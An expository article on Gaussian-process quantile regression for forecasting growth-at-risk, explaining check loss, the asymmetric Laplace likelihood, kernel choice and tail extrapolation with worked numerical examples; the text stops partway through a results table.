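# Gaussian-process quantile regression for forecasting: how the kernel and the priors affect tail predictions

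## Quantile forecasts and how they are judged

Quantile regression forecasts chosen points of a distribution. A conventional forecast of economic growth is one number, the average of the possible outcomes. A quantile forecast pairs a number with a probability, such as a 5% chance that growth falls below −1%. Koenker and Bassett introduced the method in 1978 in a linear form, in which the forecast is a weighted sum of predictors. More recent versions add a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, so that the forecast can depend nonlinearly on the predictors without anyone having to choose the shape of the relationship beforehand.

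Macroeconomists use quantile forecasts mostly to measure the risk of a downturn. Growth-at-risk is a low quantile, usually 5% or 10%, of future GDP growth given current financial conditions. According to the European Stability Mechanism (ESM, 2026), the International Monetary Fund popularised the approach in 2017, and the European Systemic Risk Board is among the institutions that now use it.

### Quantiles and the check loss

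Write τ (tau) for the quantile level, the probability that goes with a quantile. The τ-quantile of growth is the value that growth undershoots with probability τ, so τ = 0.05 marks a value with one chance in twenty of something worse. A conditional quantile is the same thing given the current values x of some predictors. With y for growth, its definition is

P( y ≤ Q(τ | x) | x ) = τ.

The conditional 5% quantile might stand near zero in a calm year and at −6% in a banking crisis.

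An average minimises a sum of squared errors. A quantile also minimises a sum, but of lopsided absolute errors. The check loss (or pinball loss) of an error u, the outcome minus the forecast, is

ρ(u) = τ·u if u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ)·|u| if u < 0.

At τ = 0.05 an outcome one point above the forecast costs 0.05, and an outcome one point below it costs 0.95.

For the five made-up growth figures −3, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the forecast q with the smallest total check loss at τ = 0.3 is 1. The figures 2, 3 and 4 lie above it by 1, 2 and 3, which adds 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 to the loss. The figure −3 lies 4 below it, which adds 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, for a total of 4.6. The total is 6.6 at q = −3 and 5.1 at q = 2.

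The loss is lowest at q = 1. As q rises from −3 to 1, four errors shrink, each reducing the loss by 0.3 per point, and one grows, adding 0.7 per point, so the loss falls by 0.5 per point. Above 1, only three errors shrink and two grow, so the loss rises by 0.5 per point. In a large sample, the loss stops falling where τ × (share of observations above q) equals (1 − τ) × (share below q), which happens only when the share below is τ.

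That argument depends only on whether each outcome is above or below the forecast. If the −3 were −30, the best forecast would still be 1, but the total loss at that forecast would rise from 4.6 to 23.5. An extreme outcome has little effect on a fitted quantile but a large effect on the total loss, which forecasters also use as a score.

### The linear benchmark

Quantile regression replaces the single number q with a formula in the predictors. For forecasting, the simplest arrangement is the direct one. For every past quarter t, pair growth h quarters later with the predictors as they stood in quarter t, and fit

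Q(τ) of yₜ₊ₕ = xₜ′β(τ)

by choosing the coefficients β(τ) that minimise the total check loss. Each τ and each h gets its own regression. The alternative is to forecast one quarter ahead and feed the result back in, which would require a forecast of every predictor as well.

The usual benchmark comes from *Vulnerable Growth* (Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone, 2019). Its predictors are current GDP growth and the National Financial Conditions Index, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago computes from about a hundred measures of money, debt, equity and banking markets. Higher values mean tighter conditions. Adrian and colleagues found that the low quantiles of US growth fall when conditions tighten, while the high quantiles hardly move. In an earlier version of the paper, which used an index of economic activity instead of current growth, Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2016) attributed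 this asymmetry to a fall in the median and a wider spread between the quantiles when financial conditions worsen. Both changes lower the low quantiles, but they roughly cancel in the high quantiles.

Others have since reproduced the result. Cho and Rho (2023), in *Reassessing growth vulnerability*, showed that it holds under estimators designed for predictors that change slowly from quarter to quarter, as the financial index does. Chernis, Coe and Vahey (2022), in *Reassessing the Dependence Between Economic Growth and Financial Conditions since 1973*, confirmed it on the original pre-2016 sample, but the key coefficients shrank when they extended the data through the pandemic to 2021Q3.

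Lin and Song (2026), in *Uniform Inference for Parameters Identified by Conditional Quantile Restrictions*, re-tested the regression on data to the end of 2025, both for growth one quarter ahead and for average growth over the next four quarters. They tested claims about the coefficient on the financial index over whole ranges of τ at once, starting with the claim that the coefficient is zero for every τ between 0.10 and 0.90. At one quarter they rejected this claim, with p-values of 0.020 and 0.027 from two versions of the test (a p-value is the chance of evidence at least this strong if the claim were true). At four quarters the p-values were 0.066 and 0.054, and they rose to 0.18 and 0.11 in a sample that ends before 2020.

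The 2019 paper became influential because of a separate question, whether the left tail responds more strongly than the average. To test this, Lin and Song compared the quantile coefficients with the slope from ordinary least squares, the standard regression for an average. At a horizon of one quarter, that slope is −1.255, and they could not reject it as a description of the low quantiles, τ from 0.05 to 0.30 (p-values 0.29 and 0.36). At four quarters, the slope is −0.601, and they clearly rejected it for the same quantiles (p-values 0.006 and 0.007). That rejection held in the pre-2020 sample and under every treatment of serial dependence they tried. The estimated coefficients are more negative at low τ and rise towards zero, or above it, at high τ.

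The evidence calls for caution because the test treats the least-squares slope as known, although it is estimated from the same data. Over the main range of τ, some constant negative coefficients also remain consistent with the data at both horizons. The left tail's extra sensitivity looks reasonably secure for growth over a year but unproven for the next quarter.

Most new work in this field still tries to beat the two-predictor regression. The drawback, as Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026) point out in *Reading the Room with AI*, is that a model that beats it may simply be using public data that those two series leave out.

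### Scores

Forecasters judge a model on a hold-out period. They forecast each quarter in it using only earlier data, then compare the forecasts with what happened. The quantile score is the check loss of a quantile forecast, computed once the outcome is known, and lower scores are better. The true quantile has the lowest expected score, so forecasters can't improve their scores on average by reporting a higher or lower value than they believe.

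A model that forecasts many quantiles needs a summary figure as well. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is (up to a factor of two) the average of the quantile scores over all levels between 0 and 1. Prüser and Huber (2024), in *Nonlinearities in macroeconomic tail risk through the lens of big data quantile regressions*, approximate it with the 19 levels 0.05, 0.10, …, 0.95:

CRPS ≈ (2/19) × Σ w(τ) × (quantile score at τ).

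The unweighted version has w(τ) = 1 for every τ. In 2011, Gneiting and Ranjan proposed weights that emphasize one tail or both.

| Version | w(τ) | at τ = 0.05 | at τ = 0.25 | at τ = 0.50 | at τ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Left tail | (1 − τ)² | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.003 |
| Right tail | τ² | 0.003 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Both tails | (2τ − 1)² | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.81 |

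The left-weighted CRPS depends less on the far left tail than its name suggests, because quantile scores are larger in the middle of a distribution and the weight falls slowly as the quantile level rises. If growth were normally distributed and every forecast were correct, the 0.05 level would contribute between 5% and 6% of the total, and the 0.05 and 0.10 levels together about 14%. A forecast can therefore achieve a good left-weighted CRPS largely through its performance at levels such as 0.25 and 0.40. Anyone interested in growth-at-risk should also look at the quantile score at 0.05 or 0.10.

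Published comparisons usually give relative scores, a model's average score divided by a benchmark's. A relative score of 0.90 means a loss 10% lower than the benchmark's. The Diebold-Mariano test checks whether such a gap could be due to chance. It averages the quarterly differences between two models' scores and divides by the standard error of that average, adjusted for correlation between neighbouring quarters. A ratio above about 2 or below about -2 is significant at the 5% level. Prüser and Huber use a version that Harvey and co-authors adjusted for small samples in 1997.

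Very few observations fall in the tail. Prüser and Huber's hold-out period, 1991Q2 to 2021Q3, has 122 quarters, so growth should fall below a correct 5% forecast in about six of them. Even if these shortfalls were independent, the count would have a 97% chance of being anywhere from two to eleven. They are not independent, because slumps tend to last more than a quarter.

A few outcomes can therefore decide which model scores better. Suppose two models' 5% forecasts always differ by one point, and six quarterly outcomes fall below both forecasts while 116 fall above both. The lower forecast adds 0.05 to the loss in each of the 116 quarters, or 5.8 in total, and subtracts 0.95 in each of the six, or 5.7 in total, so the models nearly tie. If one more outcome fell below both forecasts instead of above them, the lower forecast's total loss would be 0.9 smaller than the other's, but if one fewer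 did, it would be 1.1 larger. Ortiz and Rodrigo, whose 70 forecast targets run from 2008Q4 to 2026Q1, can expect only three or four outcomes below a 5% forecast.

### Why a straight line might fail in a tail

Straight-line quantiles can produce the asymmetry in US growth, so the asymmetry alone is not evidence of a curve. Suppose growth equals a + bx + (c + dx)ε, where x is the financial index, ε is a standard normal shock and c + dx stays positive. Tighter conditions lower the mean (b is negative) and raise the volatility (d is positive). For every τ, the τ-quantile of growth is then the straight line (a + cz) + (b + dz)x, where z is the τ-quantile of ε. With b = −1 and d = 0.6, the slope is about −2 at τ = 0.05 and about zero at τ = 0.95, which reproduces the pattern Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone found.

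The case for a curve has to rest on other evidence. *Vulnerable Growth* (2018), a post by the same three economists on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, reports that growth and financial conditions appear largely uncorrelated in normal times and strongly negatively related in downturns. If the low quantiles behave that way, a straight line will be too steep in calm quarters and too flat in a crisis, which is when the 5% forecast matters most. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (2026), a review, links the asymmetry to financial-accelerator theories, in which weaker balance sheets, wider risk premia and shrinking credit amplify one another. Such a mechanism would produce a curve, because further tightening does more harm when conditions are already tight.

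Linear quantile models also restrict the shape of the tail. Economists often smooth their quantile forecasts with a skewed t-distribution, a bell curve with adjustable lopsidedness and tail thickness. Adrian, Sasaki and Wang (2025), in *Robust Econometrics for Growth-at-Risk*, proved that if growth follows such a distribution and its quantiles are linear in the predictors all the way into the tail, the tail's thickness must be the same in a crisis as in a boom. The models also usually hold their coefficients fixed over the whole sample, which may hide changes over time in how sensitive the left tail is to credit conditions, according to *Time-Varying Quantile VAR Models* (2026).

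But there are only six bad quarters to learn from, and a flexible function can fit the noise in them. Its forecasts for the next slump will then be worse than a line's. Something other than the tail outcomes has to constrain the function, and in Bayesian statistics that is the prior, a probability distribution over a model's unknowns that expresses what the forecaster assumes before seeing the data. The likelihood is the probability (or probability density) of the observed data for given values of the unknowns. The posterior, the distribution over the unknowns after seeing the data, is the product of the prior and the likelihood, rescaled so that it sums to one.

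The prior keeps much of its influence on the posterior in the tails, where outcomes are scarce, whereas the likelihood dominates where they are plentiful. This raises the question of whether a flexible function forecasts the tails of growth better than a straight line, and under which assumptions about its smoothness and the size of its coefficients.

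## A linear quantile model with a Gaussian process added

A cautious way to let a quantile forecast bend is to keep the straight line and add a correction to it. Prüser and Huber build their nonlinear models of US growth this way. For a given quantile level τ, the model is

yₜ = xₜ′β + g(xₜ) + εₜ, with P(εₜ ≤ 0 | xₜ) = τ.

Here yₜ is growth h quarters after the predictors xₜ. The condition on the error εₜ makes xₜ′β + g(xₜ) the τ-quantile of growth, just as a mean-zero condition would make it the mean. The linear part, x′β, is the quantile regression of Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone, possibly with many more predictors. The nonlinear part, g, is a function whose shape the forecaster doesn't specify in advance. Most growth-at-risk models set g to zero, while Gaussian-process quantile regression (GP-QR) gives it a Gaussian-process prior.

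The model has a separate β and g for each τ, so a forecaster who wants 19 quantiles estimates 19 sets of coefficients and 19 functions, and nothing links them. The 5% quantile of growth can therefore be nonlinear in financial conditions while the 95% quantile is linear. But the fitted 5% quantile can also end up above the fitted 10% quantile at some values of x.

### The asymmetric Laplace likelihood

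The condition on the error pins down one point of its distribution. Minimising the check loss requires no more than that, but Bayesian estimation needs a full probability density for the data. Yu and Moyeed (2001), in *Bayesian quantile regression*, proposed the asymmetric Laplace density,

f(ε) = [τ(1 − τ)/λ] · exp(−ρ(ε)/λ),

where ρ is the check loss and λ > 0 is a scale. The density peaks at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides, but at different speeds. At τ = 0.05, errors above zero average 20λ in size and errors below zero only about 1.05λ. The area under exp(−ρ(ε)/λ) is λ/(1 − τ) to the left of zero and λ/τ to the right. Multiplying by the constant in front turns these areas into τ and 1 − τ, so the τ-quantile of the error is zero whatever the value of λ.

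If the errors in T quarters are independent, the logarithm of the likelihood is

T · log[τ(1 − τ)/λ] − (1/λ) · Σ ρ(yₜ − xₜ′β − g(xₜ)).

The unknowns β and g appear only in the sum, which is the total check loss and has a minus sign in front of it. So for any fixed λ, the β and g that maximise the likelihood also minimise the check loss. For τ = 0.3, the five made-up growth figures −3, 1, 2, 3 and 4 had a total loss of 4.6 at a forecast of 1 and 5.1 at a forecast of 2. With λ = 1, the likelihood at 1 is therefore exp(0.5), or about 1.65, times the likelihood at 2.

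The density is implausible as a description of economic growth. At τ = 0.05 it implies that the most likely growth rate is the 5% quantile, and the same growth figures would have to follow a different distribution for each τ. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) therefore treats it as a working likelihood, which statisticians use because its exponent matches the check loss, not because they think the data follow it. In *Direct Gaussian Process Quantile Regression using Expectation Propagation*, Boukouvalas, Barillec and Cornford (2012) go further and interpret the exponential of minus the check loss as a measure of how useful a forecast is, not as a probability of the data. They consider the peak of the posterior a sound estimate of the quantile but think its spread has no clear interpretation.

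To justify using the asymmetric Laplace density instead of a more realistic one, Nava and Sigrist (2026), in *Laplace Approximations for Mixed-Effects and Gaussian Process Quantile Regression*, cite a proof that Sriram and co-authors published in 2013. It shows that the posterior converges to the true quantile as data accumulate, even though the density has the wrong shape. The proof relies on the exact match between the log-likelihood and the check loss. A normal density, shifted so that its τ-quantile is zero, looks more natural but has no such guarantee. The proof does not settle how far the width of the posterior can be trusted, which depends heavily on λ.

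### The Gaussian-process prior

Without a prior, this model is useless for estimating quantiles. As long as no two quarters have identical predictors, g can take a separate value in each quarter and so pass through every observed growth rate. The total check loss is then zero for every τ, and the fitted 5% and 95% quantiles both equal the observed growth rates.

A Gaussian process supplies the missing restriction on g. By the definition in Rasmussen and Williams's (2006) textbook chapter *Regression*, g is a Gaussian process if its values at any finite set of predictor values are jointly normal. Two functions specify the process completely. The mean function gives the expected value of g at each x, and the kernel k(x, x̃) gives the covariance between g(x) and g(x̃). Using a kernel that is large for similar quarters and small for dissimilar ones means assuming that g changes gradually with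 the predictors.

Data arrive only in particular quarters, so the prior on the whole function reduces to a prior on T numbers. With g now also standing for the list g(x₁), …, g(x_T),

g ~ N(0, K),

where row s, column t of the matrix K contains k(xₛ, xₜ).

The zero in this formula is the prior mean, and it centres the model on linear quantile regression. Before seeing any data, a forecaster who knew β would expect the τ-quantile to be x′β, with departures in either direction equally likely. If the prior on β is flat, the peak of the posterior (its mode) minimises

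(1/λ) · Σ ρ(yₜ − xₜ′β − g(xₜ)) + ½ g′K⁻¹g.

The second term is a penalty that is zero when g is zero everywhere and positive otherwise, so a curve is preferred to the straight line only if it reduces the total check loss by more than λ times the penalty. Although g has a prior mean of zero, its posterior can move away from zero where the data support it. Where the data give little information about g, it stays close to zero and the forecast stays close to the line.

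Other versions of the model have no linear part. Boukouvalas and colleagues put a zero-mean Gaussian process on the whole quantile function, as do Nicolas and Le Maître (2026) in *Sequential Sparse Gaussian Process Quantile Regression*, so their forecasts drift towards a constant where data are thin. That may be harmless for computer simulators, the application Nicolas and Le Maître have in mind, because the user can run the simulator again wherever data are lacking. Growth-at-risk forecasters can't generate more data on banking crises, so it matters whether their 5% forecast keeps falling as financial conditions tighten beyond past experience or returns to a fixed number.

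Adding a Gaussian process to a simple regression is a much older idea than using one for quantiles. Rasmussen and Williams trace it to Blight and Ott, who in 1975 used a Gaussian process to model what a polynomial regression had left unexplained. They also show that if β has a normal prior with mean zero and covariance matrix B, then x′β is itself a Gaussian process with kernel x′Bx̃. The whole quantile function is then a Gaussian process with kernel k(x, x̃) + x′Bx̃. Over a narrow range of x, a smooth g looks much like a straight line, so we cannot tell from the data whether a slope belongs to β or to g. Predictions inside that range depend only on the sum, but the division matters a good deal outside it, because the line continues the slope and g usually does not.

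### One coefficient per quarter

A small example shows what the prior does. Suppose the financial index is the only predictor, and that it stands at 0, 0.2 and 3 in three quarters, two of them calm and one in a crisis. Take the squared exponential kernel, the one Prüser and Huber use, with a variance of 1 and a length scale of 1:

k(x, x̃) = exp(−(x − x̃)²/2).

The length scale sets the distance over which values of g stay strongly correlated. The two calm quarters are 0.2 apart, so their covariance is exp(−0.02), or 0.980. The crisis quarter is 3 away from the first calm quarter and 2.8 away from the second, so its covariances with them are exp(−4.5), or 0.011, and exp(−3.92), or 0.020. The table shows K and a second matrix, Z.

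| Quarter | x | K, column 1 | K, column 2 | K, column 3 | Z, column 1 | Z, column 2 | Z, column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (calm) | 0 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.011 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (calm) | 0.2 | 0.980 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.980 | 0.198 | 0 |
| 3 (crisis) | 3 | 0.011 | 0.020 | 1 | 0.011 | 0.045 | 0.999 |

Under this prior, g hardly differs between the two calm quarters, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the difference. Its value in the crisis quarter is almost independent of its values in the calm quarters.

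Z is the lower Cholesky factor of K, the matrix with zeros above its diagonal and positive entries on it that satisfies ZZ′ = K. It leads to a second way of writing the model. Let γ be a list of T independent standard normal variables and set g = Zγ. A weighted sum of normal variables is normal, and the covariance matrix of Zγ is ZZ′, which is K. The prior on g has not changed, but the model now reads

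y = Xβ + Zγ + ε,

where y, γ and ε stack the T quarters and X has one row of predictors per quarter. This is a linear quantile regression with T extra regressors, the columns of Z, and one basis coefficient γₜ for each observation. Rasmussen and Williams call the version with K the function-space view and the version with coefficients the weight-space view. The squared exponential kernel corresponds to a regression on infinitely many basis functions, but T quarters can distinguish at most T combinations of them, so T coefficients are enough. Prüser and Huber's full sample has 203 quarters, which caps the size of the nonlinear part at 203 coefficients however many predictors they include.

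In the example, the three values of g are

- g₁ = γ₁
- g₂ = 0.980γ₁ + 0.198γ₂
- g₃ = 0.011γ₁ + 0.045γ₂ + 0.999γ₃

The first coefficient sets the height of the curve in calm times. The second adjusts the second calm quarter, but a one-unit change in γ₂ moves g₂ by only 0.198. The third affects only the crisis quarter. Each diagonal entry of Z is the standard deviation of g in the corresponding quarter, given its values in the earlier quarters.

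The third column, (0, 0, 0.999), is almost exactly a dummy variable for the crisis, equal to one in that quarter and zero in all others. The last column of a lower Cholesky factor always has zeros above its final entry, so the column resembles a crisis dummy because that entry is close to one. If the third quarter had been at x = 0.1, between the two calm ones, the entry would be 0.007, and γ₃ would have next to no effect. The order of the quarters matters little here, since listing the crisis quarter first gives it the column (1, 0.011, 0.020), which is also nearly a dummy.

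In terms of γ, the penalty is half the sum of the squared coefficients. Lowering g by two points in the crisis quarter while leaving it at zero in the calm ones requires γ₃ = −2.002, which gives a penalty of about 2. Lowering g by two points in the second calm quarter alone requires γ₂ = −10.1, which gives a penalty of about 51. The prior therefore all but rules out a dip between two similar quarters, but lets g differ in a quarter unlike the others for a fairly small penalty.

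This lets the 5% quantile fall in a crisis without lowering the forecasts for calm quarters, which a straight line cannot do. But a dummy fits whatever happened in its one quarter, including chance variation, and one outcome gives very little information about a 5% quantile. The prior is therefore almost all that limits γ₃. Prüser and Huber start with the standard normal, then replace it with priors that shrink γ towards zero by amounts they estimate from the data.

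### Other ways to bend a quantile

The simplest alternative skips quantile regression. Quadrianto, Kersting and colleagues (2009), in *Kernel Conditional Quantile Estimation via Reduction Revisited*, fit an ordinary Gaussian-process regression with normal errors and read the quantiles off the resulting normal distribution:

Q(τ | x) = m(x) + s(x)z,

where m(x) and s(x) are the predicted mean and standard deviation and z is the τ-quantile of the standard normal. These quantiles never cross. If the error variance is constant they are also close to parallel wherever data are plentiful, so the 5% quantile of growth cannot fall much faster than the average.

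Quadrianto and colleagues also let the error variance change with x by giving its logarithm a separate Gaussian process. This can reproduce the pattern in US growth, where the left tail is sensitive and the right tail is steady, but it cannot produce skewness, because at every x the 5% quantile is exactly as far below the median as the 95% quantile is above it. *A Review on Quantile Regression for Stochastic Computer Experiments* (Torossian, Faivre and colleagues, 2019) notes that models of this type usually keep one distributional shape for all x.

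Simulations by Quadrianto and colleagues indicate how much assuming the wrong distribution can worsen tail predictions. With normal noise, their method, which fits a normal distribution, had an absolute error of 0.062 at τ = 0.1, against 0.082 for a method that estimates each quantile directly. With chi-squared noise, the errors were 0.529 and 0.099, because the fitted normal distribution extended below the point where the true distribution ended. At the median of the same skewed data, though, the normal method did better, with an error of 0.240 against 0.509. Boukouvalas and colleagues note that each comparison rests on one simulated sample. Growth may well have its long tail on the left, in which case a fitted normal distribution would tend to put the far-left quantiles too high.

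The direct method in that comparison was kernel quantile regression, the closest relative of GP-QR. In *Nonparametric Quantile Estimation*, Takeuchi, Le and colleagues (2006) minimise the average check loss plus a kernel-based penalty on the roughness of g. One of their variants adds unpenalised linear terms. At the observed quarters the roughness measure equals g′K⁻¹g, so this variant has the same solution as the posterior mode of GP-QR with a flat prior on β if the penalty weight is λ/T. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025), a review, gives the corresponding result for averages. With normal errors, the posterior mean of a Gaussian process is identical to the estimate from kernel ridge regression, the squared-error version of the same penalised fit.

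Takeuchi and colleagues' solution also reveals how strongly a single quarter can pull on a tail. Their fitted curve, and so the mode of GP-QR, has the form

g(x) = Σ aₜ k(x, xₜ), with each aₜ between −(1 − τ)/λ and τ/λ.

In the three-quarter example, with τ = 0.05 and λ = 1, the crisis quarter's own contribution to g(3) must lie between −0.95 and +0.05. Growth of −30 in that quarter lowers the curve no more than growth of −5 does, if both lie below the fitted quantile. A larger prior variance or a smaller λ would widen this range.

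Kernel quantile regression can thus represent any tail that the mode of GP-QR can. But it produces a single curve, while GP-QR produces a distribution over curves, which is wide where tail data are scarce. The mean of that distribution generally differs from its mode because the asymmetric Laplace likelihood makes the posterior non-normal. The two approaches look similarly accurate. Boukouvalas and colleagues compared their GP-QR method with Takeuchi and colleagues' published results for the kernel method on three small data sets at three quantile levels. The kernel method had the lower average loss in six of the nine cases, mostly by small margins.

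Polynomials and splines also fit the form g = Zγ, with different columns in Z. Prüser and Huber's polynomial version uses the squares and cubes of each predictor. A cube is 27 at x = 3 and 0.008 at x = 0.2, so a handful of extreme quarters largely determine its coefficient. The polynomial suits a tail that falls sharply as conditions worsen, and Prüser and Huber expect it to pick up sharp downturns quickly. But it also forces the curve to keep getting steeper, with the cube reaching 64 at x = 4, whether or not the economy has ever behaved that way.

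A spline joins short polynomial pieces at points called knots, so it can have one shape in a crisis and another in calm quarters. Prüser and Huber place nine knots per predictor, the top two at its 95% quantile and its maximum. Only about ten of their 203 quarters lie between those two knots. Their spline model adds up one curve for each predictor, so it cannot represent an interaction between predictors, such as tight credit doing more harm when debt is high. GP-QR can represent interactions because its kernel measures the distance between two quarters across all predictors together.

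Splines can also fail at the edge of the data. Takeuchi and colleagues compared their kernel method with linear and spline quantile regressions in 60 trials, using 20 data sets at τ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The spline software could not forecast outside the range of its training data, and it gave no usable result in 12 trials. The kernel method was significantly better than all the others in 14 trials and the spline in one, while no method was significantly better than all the others in the remaining 45. In a few trials at τ = 0.1 and 0.9, both the kernel method and the spline placed their quantiles slightly too close to the median, an error that would understate the risk in a growth-at-risk forecast.

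Regression tree forecasts are not smooth, because a tree splits the predictor space into boxes and forecasts the same quantile everywhere inside a box. A random forest combines many such trees. As Torossian and colleagues explain, the quantile forecast is an order statistic, meaning one of the observed outcomes. Trees can therefore represent a threshold beyond which the left tail drops sharply, and any amount of skewness within a box. But a single tree whose box holds 20 observations or fewer returns the worst of them as its 5% quantile, and no tree or forest can forecast an outcome worse than the worst in its data. GP-QR can forecast a worse outcome because its linear part keeps falling.

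The standard quantile forest has a second weakness in the tails. It chooses each split to reduce squared deviations from the average on either side, so it does not systematically favor splits on a predictor that widens the distribution of growth without moving its average, even if that predictor is the best available warning of a slump. GP-QR fits the check loss at the chosen τ, which lets such a predictor affect the 5% quantile directly, through β or g.

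## What the kernel assumes about quarters unlike any seen before

Estimation produces values of g only for the quarters in the data, but a forecast needs g at the current values of the predictors, which usually match no earlier quarter exactly. The kernel determines how much information from past quarters carries over to the new one, ranging from nearly all of it when the predictors are close to their values in earlier quarters to almost none when they are far from them.

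### How quickly similarity fades

The squared exponential kernel in its general form is

k(x, x̃) = v · exp(−r²/2), with r² = Σ (xⱼ − x̃ⱼ)²/ℓⱼ².

Here v is the prior variance of g at any point, and r is the distance between two quarters after dividing each predictor j by its own length scale ℓⱼ. With one predictor and v = ℓ = 1, this kernel is the one used in the three-quarter example. Many applications use a single ℓ for all predictors. With separate length scales, g can change quickly along a predictor with a short ℓⱼ but hardly changes along one with a very long ℓⱼ.

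*Gaussian Process Vector Autoregressions and Macroeconomic Uncertainty* (Hauzenberger, Huber and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how the length scale ℓ changes a fitted curve, using US GDP growth from 2005 to 2015 as a function of the previous quarter's macroeconomic uncertainty index. With ℓ = 10, the fit is almost a straight line. With ℓ near 3, fitted growth stays between 2.3% and 2.5% until the index reaches about 1.7, drops steeply, and then levels off at very high uncertainty. With ℓ = 0.5, the drop is slightly more pronounced. The levelling off may reflect only the model's constant mean, since few quarters had uncertainty that high.

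The other common choice is the Matérn 5/2 kernel,

k(x, x̃) = v · (1 + √5·r + 5r²/3) · exp(−√5·r),

which Nicolas and Le Maître use for GP-QR, with one length scale per input. Functions drawn from the squared exponential prior have derivatives of every order, while those drawn from the Matérn 5/2 prior have only two, so they can change direction more abruptly. The correlations also fade differently with distance.

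| Distance r | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 0.980 | 0.607 | 0.135 | 0.011 | 0.0003 |
| Matérn 5/2 | 0.968 | 0.524 | 0.139 | 0.028 | 0.005 |

At a distance of 3, the Matérn correlation is two and a half times the squared exponential correlation, but still only about 0.03. The length scale matters far more than the choice between these two kernels, since doubling ℓ raises the squared exponential correlation between the same two quarters from 0.011 to 0.32.

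### The forecast at a new point

Let x* be the predictors in the new quarter and k* the list of prior covariances between g(x*) and the values of g in the T observed quarters. All these values are jointly normal under the prior, so the standard rule for conditional normal distributions applies. Given g in the observed quarters, g(x*) is normal with

mean k*′K⁻¹g and variance k(x*, x*) − k*′K⁻¹k*.

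Past growth rates carry information about g(x*) only through g at the observed quarters. The rule therefore holds for any likelihood, including the asymmetric Laplace, and the posterior mean of the new quantile is

x*′E(β) + k*′K⁻¹E(g),

where E denotes a posterior mean. With normal errors, E(g) has a closed formula. With the asymmetric Laplace likelihood it does not, and the forecaster has to compute it numerically.

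In the three-quarter example, the financial index stood at 0 and 0.2 in the calm quarters and at 3 in the crisis. For a new quarter at 2.8, the formula gives

g(2.8) ≈ −0.14g₁ + 0.15g₂ + 0.98g₃.

The contributions of the two calm quarters nearly cancel because the prior makes g₁ and g₂ almost equal, so g(2.8) is close to 98% of the crisis value, g₃. The standard deviation of g(2.8) given the other three values is 0.20. For a new quarter at 6, the weight on g₃ is 0.011, the other two weights are even smaller, and the standard deviation returns to its prior value of 1.

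To see the effect on a tail forecast, suppose the fitted g is 0 in the calm quarters and −2 in the crisis, and the linear part of the 5% quantile is −0.5x. The table shows the quantile after adding the nonlinear part under each kernel, and under a cubic term scaled to equal −2 at x = 3.

| Financial index x | Linear part alone | With squared exponential | With Matérn 5/2 | With cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
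| 2.8 | −1.4 | −3.4 | −3.3 | −3.0 |
| 3 | −1.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| 4 | −2.0 | −3.2 | −3.1 | −6.7 |
| 5 | −2.5 | −2.8 | −2.8 | −11.8 |
| 6 | −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.1 | −19.0 |

At the crisis's index value of 2.8, the three versions' forecasts differ by at most 0.4 points. At x = 6, the cubic forecasts a 5% quantile of −19, based on one quarter at about half that index value, while the forecasts from both kernels return to the line.

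As the Gaussian-process forecasts return to the linear part, the 5% quantile rises from −3.5 at x = 3 to −2.8 at x = 5, so the forecast improves as financial conditions get worse. Nothing in the data supports this. It happens because the dip in g fades faster than the linear part falls. A dip of depth 2 with a length scale of 1 fades by up to 1.2 points per unit of x, so the quantile rises over some range of x whenever the linear slope is shallower than −1.2.

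In an unprecedented quarter, the linear part produces the tail forecast. The kernel only sets how far from past experience a quarter must be to count as unprecedented. So the forecast depends on how the fit divided the crisis's effect between β and g, which depends largely on their priors. If the fit had attributed the whole −3.5 to the slope, the forecast at x = 6 would be −7.

### Whether predictors may interact

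With several predictors, "far from past experience" can mean two things. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the squared exponential kernel with one length scale per predictor multiplies together one factor for each predictor. The additive alternative sums them:

k(x, x̃) = v · Σ exp(−(xⱼ − x̃ⱼ)²/(2ℓⱼ²)).

The additive kernel makes g a sum of separate curves, one per predictor. Like Prüser and Huber's spline model, it therefore rules out interactions between predictors, which the multiplicative kernel allows.

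Multiplicative and additive kernels also behave differently in a new kind of crisis. Suppose credit conditions and debt were both at 3 in the only past crisis, and a new quarter has credit conditions at 3 and debt at 0. With length scales of 1, the multiplicative correlation between the two quarters is 1 × 0.011, so the past crisis has almost no effect on the nonlinear part, g, in the new quarter. The additive correlation is (1 + 0.011)/2, or about 0.51, because the curve for credit conditions carries over in full. A single unfamiliar predictor value therefore removes what was learned from the past crisis across the whole of a multiplicative g, but only from that predictor's own curve in an additive g. Whether the additive kernel's carryover is an advantage depends on whether the past crisis was severe because of credit conditions alone or because of their combination with debt.

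In *A Bayesian Gaussian Process Dynamic Factor Model*, Chernis, Mumtaz and colleagues (2025) tested both kernels on US data. A dynamic factor model compresses many series into a few common factors. Theirs uses 105 quarterly series and two, four or eight factors. Each series is an unknown function of the factors, and the function has a Gaussian-process prior. The factors follow a linear model with four lags. They forecast output, employment, consumer prices and the federal funds rate over a hold-out period from 1992Q1 to 2023Q4, and the benchmark is a linear model with four factors.

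Over the full period, a two-factor Gaussian-process model with time-varying volatility had the best joint score at every horizon. Its loss was about 14% below the benchmark's at one quarter and about 6% below at two years. Leaving out the pandemic cut the one-quarter gain to about 9% and left the two-year gain unchanged. The next table gives relative energy scores, which extend the CRPS to several variables, for models with time-varying volatility. It stops in 2007Q4, before the financial crisis.

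| Model | Factors | One quarter | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative | 2 | 0.990 | 0.984 | 0.953 |
| Additive | 2 | 1.004 | 0.975 | 0.952 |
| Linear | 2 | 0.957 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| Multiplicative | 4 | 1.003 | 0.987 | 0.963 |
| Additive | 4 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.955 |

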